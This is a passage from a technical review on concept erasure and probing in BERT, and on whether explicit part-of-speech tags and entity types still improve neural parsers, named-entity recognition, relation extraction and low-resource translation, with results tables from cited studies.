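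Mean projection and LEACE don't use probes, but they too remove information that is correlated with the tags. Belrose and colleagues show that blocking all linear probes requires removing every correlation between the tags and the coordinates of the vectors. Determiners and conjunctions are much more common than most nouns, so any coordinate that tracks word frequency will correlate with the tags, and LEACE will have to change it. Some of the damage to function words may therefore come from losing frequency information. The restoration test can't settle this, because the retrained layer can learn from the tag that a determiner is probably a common word.

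Non-linear information causes the opposite error. In the earlier example where only the product of two coordinates separates nouns from verbs, both categories have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests erased vectors with non-linear probes for the same reason. Nullspace projection has the same problem. After 35 rounds of erasing gender from GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues got 49% accuracy from a linear probe but 85% from one with a hidden layer.

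BERT's later layers are not linear, so they may be able to use information that a linear erasure leaves behind. This weakens the evidence from tests in which erasure doesn't lower accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need a property if it keeps its accuracy after the property has been suppressed, though a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that it does. The first inference holds only if the suppression is complete. The phrase-boundary result shows that BERT's word predictions don't need the linear form of that information in the last layer, but BERT may still use it in another form or in earlier layers.

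Elazar and colleagues suggested replacing nullspace projection with a non-linear method once one became available. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents such a method and reports settings in which the accuracy of non-linear probes falls almost to chance. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the erasure more thorough but again risks removing too much. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can defeat every non-linear probe without destroying other information.

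### Changing a property instead of removing it

Every English noun is singular or plural, and every word in a sentence has a part of speech. Erasing this information therefore produces vectors that don't correspond to any real text. An alternative is to change the property to another value and check whether the model's predictions change to match.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on BERT. They gave it sentences like *the boy with the keys ___ the door*, where the missing verb has to agree with *boy*, and edited its last-layer vector for the gap. Separate probes then measured how fully each method had changed the subject's grammatical number in that vector and how well it had preserved the number of *keys*. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

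| Method | Effect on subject number | Change achieved | Other noun's number preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | reverses it | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | reverses it | 0.89 | 0.40 |

RLACE is another linear erasure method, and FGSM changes the vector in whatever way most affects a non-linear probe. AlterRep uses the same probes as nullspace projection, but pushes the vector across their decision boundaries instead of removing their directions. Since AlterRep and nullspace projection find the same directions, the large difference between their results must come from how each method uses those directions.

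The low scores for removal may be partly an artifact of the test. A removal counted as complete only if it made the separate probe give singular and plural equal probabilities, and that probe had not been trained on erased vectors. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE or mean projection.

The effect on BERT's predictions is easier to interpret. BERT normally chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, but with most settings of AlterRep it almost always chose the form that fitted the reversed number. General damage would more likely have left it guessing, with about half its answers right. A similar experiment for parts of speech could change a vector from noun to verb and check whether the model's predictions become verbs. For entity types, it could change *Washington* from a person to a place and check whether the model continues the sentence accordingly.

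## Whether explicit tags still help as extra input

Researchers test whether tags are still worth supplying by training the same system with and without them. This is separate from testing whether a model uses a property, which involves removing that property from the model's vectors.

In a neural system, a tag usually enters as one more vector. A typical parser represents word $i$ as

$$x_i = e_i^{\text{word}} \oplus e_i^{\text{char}} \oplus e_i^{\text{tag}}$$

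where $\oplus$ means joining the vectors end to end. The first vector stands for the whole word, a small network computes the second from the word's letters, and the parser learns the third, one for each tag. The version without tags leaves out the third vector.

A full test compares models given no tags, predicted tags from an automatic tagger, and gold tags from human annotators. A real system would have to use predicted tags, while gold tags give an upper limit on how much tags can help. Taggers make fewer mistakes on sentences they were trained on, so a parser trained with their tags for those sentences would learn to rely on tags too much. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Is POS Tagging Necessary or Even Helpful for Neural Dependency Parsing?*, avoided this by splitting the training data into five parts and tagging each part with a tagger trained on the other four.

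### What a predicted tag can add

A tagger computes its tags from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain information the sentence lacks. They can still help in two ways.

First, explicit tags can make the information easier to use. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes, 2026) gives the example *the just judges pen firm drafts*, in which every word except *the* can be more than one part of speech. A parser that receives the tags determiner, adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun can apply a pattern it learned from thousands of other sentences, even if it has rarely seen these words. Without the tags, it has to work out the categories and the structure together.

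A tag can also give the parser information from the tagger's own training data. If *drafts* never occurs in the parser's training data but often occurs as a noun in the tagger's, the tag can tell the parser that the word is probably a noun. Tagging text takes much less work than drawing full syntax trees, so there is often more tagged text available.

Gold tags are different because they come from someone who understood the sentence, and they may contain information that no available program could have computed from the text. They can also narrow down the labels that the parser has to predict. In Universal Dependencies, for example, a word tagged as an auxiliary almost always has one of two grammatical relations to its head. The gain from gold tags is therefore an optimistic estimate of the gain from a better tagger.

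### Parsers before BERT

Most of the evidence comes from dependency parsing, where the system links each word to its head and labels the link. The main measure is the labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words that receive both the right head and the right label.

Smith, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2018) report in *An Investigation of the Interactions Between Pre-Trained Word Embeddings, Character Models* that POS tags improved Danqi Chen and Christopher Manning's 2014 neural parser by 1.7 points on English and almost 10 on Chinese. The Chinese figure is closer to an upper limit because Chen and Manning used gold tags for that language. Two later parsers, which used recurrent networks to take in more of the sentence, gained less from tags, improving by 0.6 and 0.3 points on English and 6.6 and 4.4 on Chinese.

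Smith and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves on nine languages. They started with a parser that learned its word vectors from scratch, and added static pretrained word vectors (like GloVe's), character-based vectors and predicted tags in every combination. The table gives average LAS.

| What the parser already has | Without tags | With predicted tags | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors learned from scratch | 67.7 | 75.9 | 8.2 |
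| Pretrained word vectors | 76.1 | 79.2 | 3.1 |
| Character-based vectors | 78.3 | 79.9 | 1.6 |
| Both | 80.3 | 81.0 | 0.7 |

Character-based vectors reduce the gain from tags more than pretrained vectors do, although the parser learns them from the treebank alone. Like tags, they help with the many words that appear only once or never in a training set of a few thousand sentences, because an ending such as *-ly* or *-ing* links an unfamiliar word to familiar ones. Tags, pretrained vectors and character-based vectors all helped most with rare words and with nouns, verbs and adjectives, so it makes sense that adding the third to any two of them helps little.

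The quality of the tags also mattered. The table uses tags from a strong tagger. With tags from a weaker one, the simplest parser still gained 5.7 points, but the fullest parser lost 0.1. Gold tags improved the fullest parser by 3.5 points, mostly on function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries. The fullest parser could therefore still benefit from correct tags, but neither tagger got enough of the useful ones right.

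Zhou and colleagues found even less use for predicted tags in a stronger parser. On English development data, it scored 93.4 with word vectors alone, 93.9 with tags added, 94.0 with characters added, and 93.9 with both added. Tags and characters each helped by about half a point, but using both brought no further gain.

They also tried joint tagging, in which one system learns to tag and parse together. In their best design, the parser receives the vectors from which the tagger predicts tags, not the tags themselves, so it can use the tagger's uncertainty instead of relying on a single, possibly wrong, label. For Chinese, they could also train the tagger on an extra corpus of newspaper text with a different tag set. The table gives LAS on the test data.

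| Parser | English | Chinese, CoNLL-2009 | Chinese, Treebank 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without BERT, no tags | 94.34 | 86.00 | 85.40 |
| Without BERT, predicted tags as input | 94.27 | 85.98 | 85.28 |
| Without BERT, joint tagging | 94.53 | 86.44 | 85.88 |
| Without BERT, joint tagging and extra corpus | – | 86.85 | 86.27 |
| With BERT, no tags | 95.14 | 89.42 | 88.75 |
| With BERT, joint tagging | 95.25 | 89.68 | 88.84 |
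| With BERT, joint tagging and extra corpus | – | 89.76 | 89.04 |

Predicted tags were already redundant in this parser before BERT was added. All the versions used pretrained static word vectors, so the result doesn't rule out a role for pretraining. But a static vector is the same for every occurrence of *back*, so the parser must have learned from the treebank how to tell the word's uses apart.

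Tag information could still help the parser when joint tagging supplied it in a better form. Without BERT, the gains were 0.2 to 0.5 points, rising to 0.9 on both Chinese datasets with the extra corpus. With BERT, they fell to 0.1 on English and at most 0.3 on Chinese, and only the version with the extra corpus reached 0.3 on both Chinese datasets. Zhou and colleagues ran each system only once, though they found little variation between runs in a preliminary check. They did not test BERT with predicted tags as ordinary input, so their results show only that BERT shrinks the benefit of joint tagging.

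### How accurate the tags have to be

If gold tags help and predicted ones don't, a better tagger might close the gap. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2020) tested this on nine languages in *On the Frailty of Universal POS Tags for Neural UD Parsers*. They saved taggers at different points in training, from 60% accuracy upwards, and used each one's tags in a graph-based parser, which scores every possible link and picks the best tree, and a transition-based parser, which builds the tree one step at a time.

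Parsers trained on gold tags and then given predicted ones scored higher when the tagger was more accurate. For parsers trained on predicted tags, the tagger's accuracy made hardly any difference, presumably because they learned not to rely on the tags. Almost none of these parsers beat the version without tags, and the few that did, by a small margin, used the least accurate taggers. Larger character-based vectors didn't change the result.

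These taggers mostly fell below the accuracy at which tags seemed likely to help, so Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez added four treebanks that are easier to tag. The table shows the change in LAS from using predicted tags.

| Treebank | Tagging accuracy | Graph-based parser | Transition-based parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 98.3 | −0.76 | +0.11 |
| Japanese | 97.7 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Polish | 97.5 | −0.97 | −0.03 |
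| Latin | 97.5 | −0.27 | −0.26 |

They conclude that predicted tags help only when they are almost as good as gold tags, at around 98% accuracy or above. That is a demanding standard, since human annotators reach only about 97% on the finer Penn tags for English. However, the evidence for an exact threshold is thin. Even the Catalan tags, which were the most accurate, lowered the graph-based parser's score by three quarters of a point. It is safer to conclude that good taggers, even at 98% accuracy, helped these parsers little.

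In a follow-up, *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*, Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021) looked for the source of the gold tags' advantage. They trained a graph-based parser on eleven languages from different families and hid some of the tags in two of the conditions. The table gives LAS for four of the languages and the average over all eleven.

| Tags supplied | Arabic | Japanese | Tamil | Vietnamese | Average |
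|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.29 | 93.15 | 65.61 | 58.43 | 77.52 |
| Predicted | 82.87 | 92.72 | 64.50 | 60.09 | 77.72 |
| Predicted, with the wrong ones hidden | 84.45 | 94.39 | 66.01 | 65.18 | 79.61 |
| Gold, only where the tagger was wrong | 84.17 | 94.41 | 70.24 | 65.42 | 79.95 |
| Gold | 84.73 | 95.30 | 71.95 | 70.87 | 81.79 |

The taggers were wrong on about 5% of the words. Correcting the tags for just those words raised the average by 2.4 points, more than half of the 4.3-point gain from tagging every word correctly. In Tamil, this gave nearly three quarters of the full gain. The tags that would help a parser are therefore largely the ones that taggers get wrong.

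The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of those tags. In the fourth condition, tags appear only on words the tagger got wrong, so they also mark which words confuse taggers, and such words tend to occur in unusual structures. The third condition has the same weakness, since choosing which predictions to hide requires the gold tags. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez suggest building taggers that leave a word untagged when their confidence is low, but these would sometimes assign a wrong tag with high confidence.

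Wrong tags seem to cause parsing errors. In Zhou and colleagues' joint system for Chinese, words with correct tags had a LAS of 88.4, while words with wrong tags had only 42.6. Part of this difference must come from words that are hard both to tag and to parse. But the errors follow a pattern that difficulty alone wouldn't explain. When the system tagged an adjective as a noun, it still found the right head 93% of the time, but it got both the head and the label right only 15% of the time. Confusing common nouns with proper nouns had little effect on either measure, because they play much the same role in a sentence.

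### Parsers built on pretrained models

In the later systems, contextual pretraining improved parsers far more than predicted tags did. Grünewald, Friedrich and Kuhn (2020), in *Applying Occam's Razor to Transformer-Based Dependency Parsing*, built a simple parser on XLM-R, trained all the weights together and gave it no tags. On 10 of 12 languages, at least one version beat the best earlier result. Switching from multilingual BERT to XLM-R raised the Finnish score from 88.9 to 94.4, a larger change than tags made to any of the stronger parsers above, except when the tags were gold.

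A parser that scores well without tags might still benefit from them. Grünewald and colleagues tested whether parsing improves when the model also predicts tags, rather than receiving them as input, and found that it usually gets worse. When the same model also had to predict POS tags and other grammatical features, LAS fell from 94.36 to 93.11 on Finnish and from 91.91 to 91.50 on English. During training, the model learned tagging within a few passes and parsing much more slowly, which suggests that the tagging tasks dominated the training signal. Reducing the tagging tasks to 5% of their normal weight restored most of the parsing accuracy.

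Differences in design may explain why this result seems to contradict the small gains from joint tagging with BERT. Zhou and colleagues fed the tagger's vectors into the parser, while Grünewald and colleagues trained both tasks on one shared representation, whose weights had to serve both. Grünewald and colleagues also predicted much more than parts of speech, so predicting POS tags alone may do less harm.

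In *Enhancing deep neural networks with morphological information*, Klemen, Krsnik and Robnik-Šikonja (2020) tested whether explicit tags still help BERT by giving it both POS tags and features such as gender and tense as input. They also gave these to recurrent networks without BERT. They tested parsing in 16 languages, named-entity recognition in 11, and comment filtering, such as spotting hate speech, in six.

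| Task | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, predicted tags and features | improves | no practical gain |
| Parsing, hand-checked tags and features | improves | improves |
| Named-entity recognition, predicted | improves | no practical gain |
| Comment filtering, predicted | no gain | no practical gain |

This study is useful because it compares recurrent networks with BERT. On comment filtering, tags helped neither kind of system, probably because the task doesn't depend much on grammar, so BERT's result there doesn't show what it learned in pretraining. On parsing and named-entity recognition, the same sort of predicted tags helped the recurrent networks but not BERT. This is the most direct evidence here that pretraining makes predicted tags redundant.

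Hand-checked tags still improved BERT's parsing, though they helped monolingual models less than multilingual ones. Klemen and colleagues take a gain from tags to mean that BERT did not fully capture the tag information in pretraining. That is reasonable, but hand-checked tags also contain the annotator's judgement on cases that no tagger gets right, so they might help even a model that had captured everything a tagger could compute. In the amnesic probing experiments, adding the correct tags to BERT's intact vectors also improved word prediction accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

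### Parts of speech in named-entity recognition

A proper-noun tag is a clue that a word belongs to a name, so POS tags might help a model find names even when they no longer help it parse. Kittask, Milintsevich and Sirts (2020), in *Evaluating multilingual BERT for Estonian*, tested this with four multilingual models. They either added a vector for the tag to the model's input or joined it to the model's output, just before the final classifier. The table gives F1 with POS tags alone, using the better of the two methods. The last column gives F1 for the same models without tags but with a maximum input of 512 tokens instead of 128.

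| Model | No tags | POS tags added | No tags, longer maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 86.5 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 85.5 | 83.5 | 85.9 |
| XLM-100 | 88.1 | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.1 |

With tags, two models improved and two got worse. Even the two-point gain for multilingual BERT is doubtful, because raising the maximum length improved the score by almost as much, although most sentences were too short to be affected. Differences of a point or two may therefore reflect the training settings, or chance, more than the tags. XLM-RoBERTa also did slightly better without tags, at 90.1, when it read several sentences at once.

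How the tags were added made a larger difference. DistilBERT's score fell from 85.5 to 70.3 when Kittask and colleagues added POS and morphological vectors to its input. Pretraining had fitted the model's weights to a certain kind of input vector, and adding new, randomly initialized vectors changed that input. A failed attempt to add tags to a pretrained model can therefore result from disrupted input rather than redundant tags.

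The case for tags is better when the system has very few examples. Chen, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Encoders for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*, compared ordinary BERT with a BERT first fine-tuned to predict POS tags. They froze both models and trained a linear classifier to distinguish five entity types at a time.

| Examples per type | CoNLL-2003, BERT | CoNLL-2003, BERT trained on tags | OntoNotes, BERT | OntoNotes, BERT trained on tags |
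|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 43.0 | 42.7 | 50.9 |
| 5 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 74.7 | 66.2 |
| 10 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 80.9 | 68.0 |

With one example per type, training on tags improved F1 by about 9 points on average across eight datasets, but with five or more examples it made the results worse on most of them. This is probably because the tagging task brings the vectors of words in the same category closer together, which helps a classifier that has very few examples but also blurs distinctions that POS tags don't make, such as between an organisation and a place. Chen and colleagues changed the model's weights instead of supplying tags as input, so this is indirect evidence. It fits the idea that BERT's vectors can contain information that is too hard to learn to extract from a handful of examples.

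### Entity types in relation extraction

At first glance, tags still seem clearly useful for relation extraction. The system receives a sentence with two marked names and has to choose the relation between them, such as birthplace, or decide that there is none. Entity types narrow the choice, for example by ruling out a birthplace relation between two cities.

Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with two input formats on TACRED, a standard dataset with 42 classes. The untyped format only marks where the names are. The typed format also gives their types, taken from a named-entity tagger, so in *Bill was born in Seattle* it labels *Bill* as a person and *Seattle* as a city. Zhou and Chen ran the same comparison on Re-TACRED, for which other researchers had refined the relation definitions and relabelled the whole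 dataset.

| Model | TACRED, untyped | TACRED, typed | Gain | Re-TACRED, untyped | Re-TACRED, typed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.4 | 71.5 | 3.1 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 0.2 |
| BERT-large | 69.7 | 72.9 | 3.2 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.4 | 74.6 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 0.6 |

The 3-point gain on TACRED is substantial, and it comes from models whose vectors already contain a lot of information about entity types. Edge probes on BERT predict those types with an F1 of about 96. If the comparison had ended there, it would be a good counterexample to the claim that decodable tags are redundant.

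Most of the gain disappears with better labels. To find out why, Zhou and Chen kept the original training data and tested only on the TACRED examples whose labels the revision left unchanged. The gains there were 0.5, 1.5 and 0.8 points. Zhou and Chen suspect that some of the original annotators chose a relation by looking at the two names without reading the whole sentence. In that case, knowing the types would help a model reproduce the annotators' guesses. The remaining gains are small but all positive, so types may still help a little, and BERT-large's 1.5 points would be useful in practice.

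Names evidently give a pretrained model information that a type label like "person" leaves out. Zhou and Chen also tested inputs in which each name was replaced with its type, so that a sentence might state only that some person was born in some city. On TACRED, BERT-base did slightly better with types alone than with names alone. But on Re-TACRED examples whose names did not occur in training, it scored 83.8 with types alone and 87.0 with both names and types.

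The form of the types also mattered. RoBERTa scored 74.6 on TACRED with the types written as ordinary words set off by punctuation, and 71.0 with new symbols for them. The information was the same, but RoBERTa already had vectors for the words *person* and *city* from pretraining and had to learn the new symbols from scratch. RoBERTa's gain on Re-TACRED may therefore be slightly inflated, because the untyped version there used new symbols and the typed version used punctuation. *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction* (2020) also found that types help more when they are part of the input text than when the system adds them after the language model has processed the sentence. Its typed markers improved F1 by 5.0 and 7.4 points on two datasets over text with no markers around the names, so much of that gain may come from marking the names rather than from giving their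 types.

### Languages that the model hardly knows

Tags should be most useful when a tagger has seen text that the language model hasn't. Thronson and colleagues studied such a case in translation from Beja, Chintang, Chukchi, Coptic and Xibe into English, using recent language models including GPT-5.6 Terra. These languages have little text online, but linguists have annotated about 6,000 to 60,000 words of each.

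Each prompt contained the sentence and dictionary entries for its words. The richer prompts also gave each word's part of speech and its grammatical link to another word, for instance that a word is a noun and the subject of a particular verb. With only a dictionary, the model has to guess how the words fit together, and it can easily misread ambiguous words and produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. The grammatical analysis rules out many of these misreadings.

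The added analyses improved translation beyond what the dictionary achieved. Manual analyses helped more, but predicted ones also helped consistently, even with POS accuracy between 82% (Chukchi) and 96% (Coptic) and parser LAS between 44 and 77. These scores are well below the accuracies at which tags did not help ordinary parsers. This is probably because those parsers had already learned the grammar from the same treebank as the tagger, while a language model that knows almost no Chukchi has no other source for the grammar.

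Thronson and colleagues supplied POS tags together with the parse, so the gain can't be credited to the tags alone, and the parse may account for most of it. Still, labels computed from the sentence helped a large pretrained model here, because the programs that computed them had learned from data the model lacked.

### From decodable to redundant

Some people cite probing to explain why tags are no longer needed. They argue that a probe can read the tags from the model's vectors, so the model already encodes them and supplying them again can't help. The experiments support this argument for predicted tags in well-resourced languages, when the system has plenty of training data for its task. The argument is much weaker outside those conditions.

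Contextual pretraining can't be the whole explanation for why predicted tags no longer help strong parsers, because they had stopped helping before those parsers used BERT. A broader version of the argument may still hold, since any network trained to parse could benefit from learning word categories. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez tested this by freezing their trained parsers and training a new classifier on top to predict tags. Its accuracy ranged from 75% for Tamil to 94% for Arabic, somewhat below that of taggers trained for the job, so the parsers had learned a good deal about parts of speech from trees. They also tended to fail on the same words as the taggers. About 62% of the taggers' errors were errors for the parsers too, compared with about 11% expected if the mistakes were unrelated.

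But decodability did not predict where tags would help. If tags help by supplying information that the parser's vectors lack, the gain should be largest where the tagger most outperforms the classifier on those vectors. The widest gap was in Tamil, where the tagger was right 89% of the time and the classifier 75%, yet predicted tags lowered the parser's LAS by 1.1 points. The largest gain, 1.7 points, was in Vietnamese, where the gap was only about 4 points. The evidence is limited, since it covers only eleven languages and the Tamil treebank is tiny, but it suggests that a probe score alone is a poor guide to whether tags are worth adding.

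The other difficulty is that a probe's score is averaged over all words, while most of the benefit of gold tags comes from the few words that taggers get wrong. A probe can therefore score high even when predicted tags add nothing and gold tags add several points. Probing only the words on which good taggers disagree with the annotators would be a better way to predict whether tags will help.

*Every Part Has Its Role*, a recent study of further training, also found that gains on tasks did not closely follow gains in how easily parts of speech could be decoded. It trained Llama-3-8B on sentences in which a noun, verb or adjective had been replaced with a related word, such as *hurried* for *ran*, and compared each model with one trained on repeated copies of the original sentences. Changing verbs gave the best average result on seven classification tasks in six of eight settings, with gains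 of 0.5 to 4.5 points, but lowered accuracy in the other two. The replacements raised probe scores by at most 0.05 percentage points on average across layers, compared with the matched models. Changing all three parts of speech together raised probe scores by up to 0.17 points but did not consistently improve task results.

This is evidence that a change can help a model without making its tags more readable. It doesn't test redundancy, because the model never received the tags, which only determined which words to replace. The improvements also depend heavily on a few results. In the setting with the 4.5-point average gain, verb replacement raised accuracy by 30.9 points on one of the seven GLUE tasks. That result alone would account for nearly all of the average gain.

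None of these experiments covers question answering, another task in which older systems used entity types. Given the relation-extraction results, entity types seem unlikely to help a modern model much with question answering, but only a comparison with and without them on that task could show whether they do.

### Tags as the wanted output

People may want tags even where they are useless as input to another model. A linguist counting adjectives in a corpus needs POS tags, and a company searching contracts for the names of its competitors needs entity types. For these uses, a high probe score suggests that the model would work well as a tagger, whether or not its tags would improve a parser.

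Pretraining has made such taggers better. On Estonian, Kittask and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa to 97.8% accuracy on universal POS tags, compared with 97.2% for the better of two earlier systems. Grünewald and colleagues' combined model tagged Finnish with 98.5% accuracy while also parsing it. Anyone who needs both tags and parses has to choose between a combined model, whose parsing accuracy was 1.25 points lower, and a separate tagger whose tags are kept out of the parser.
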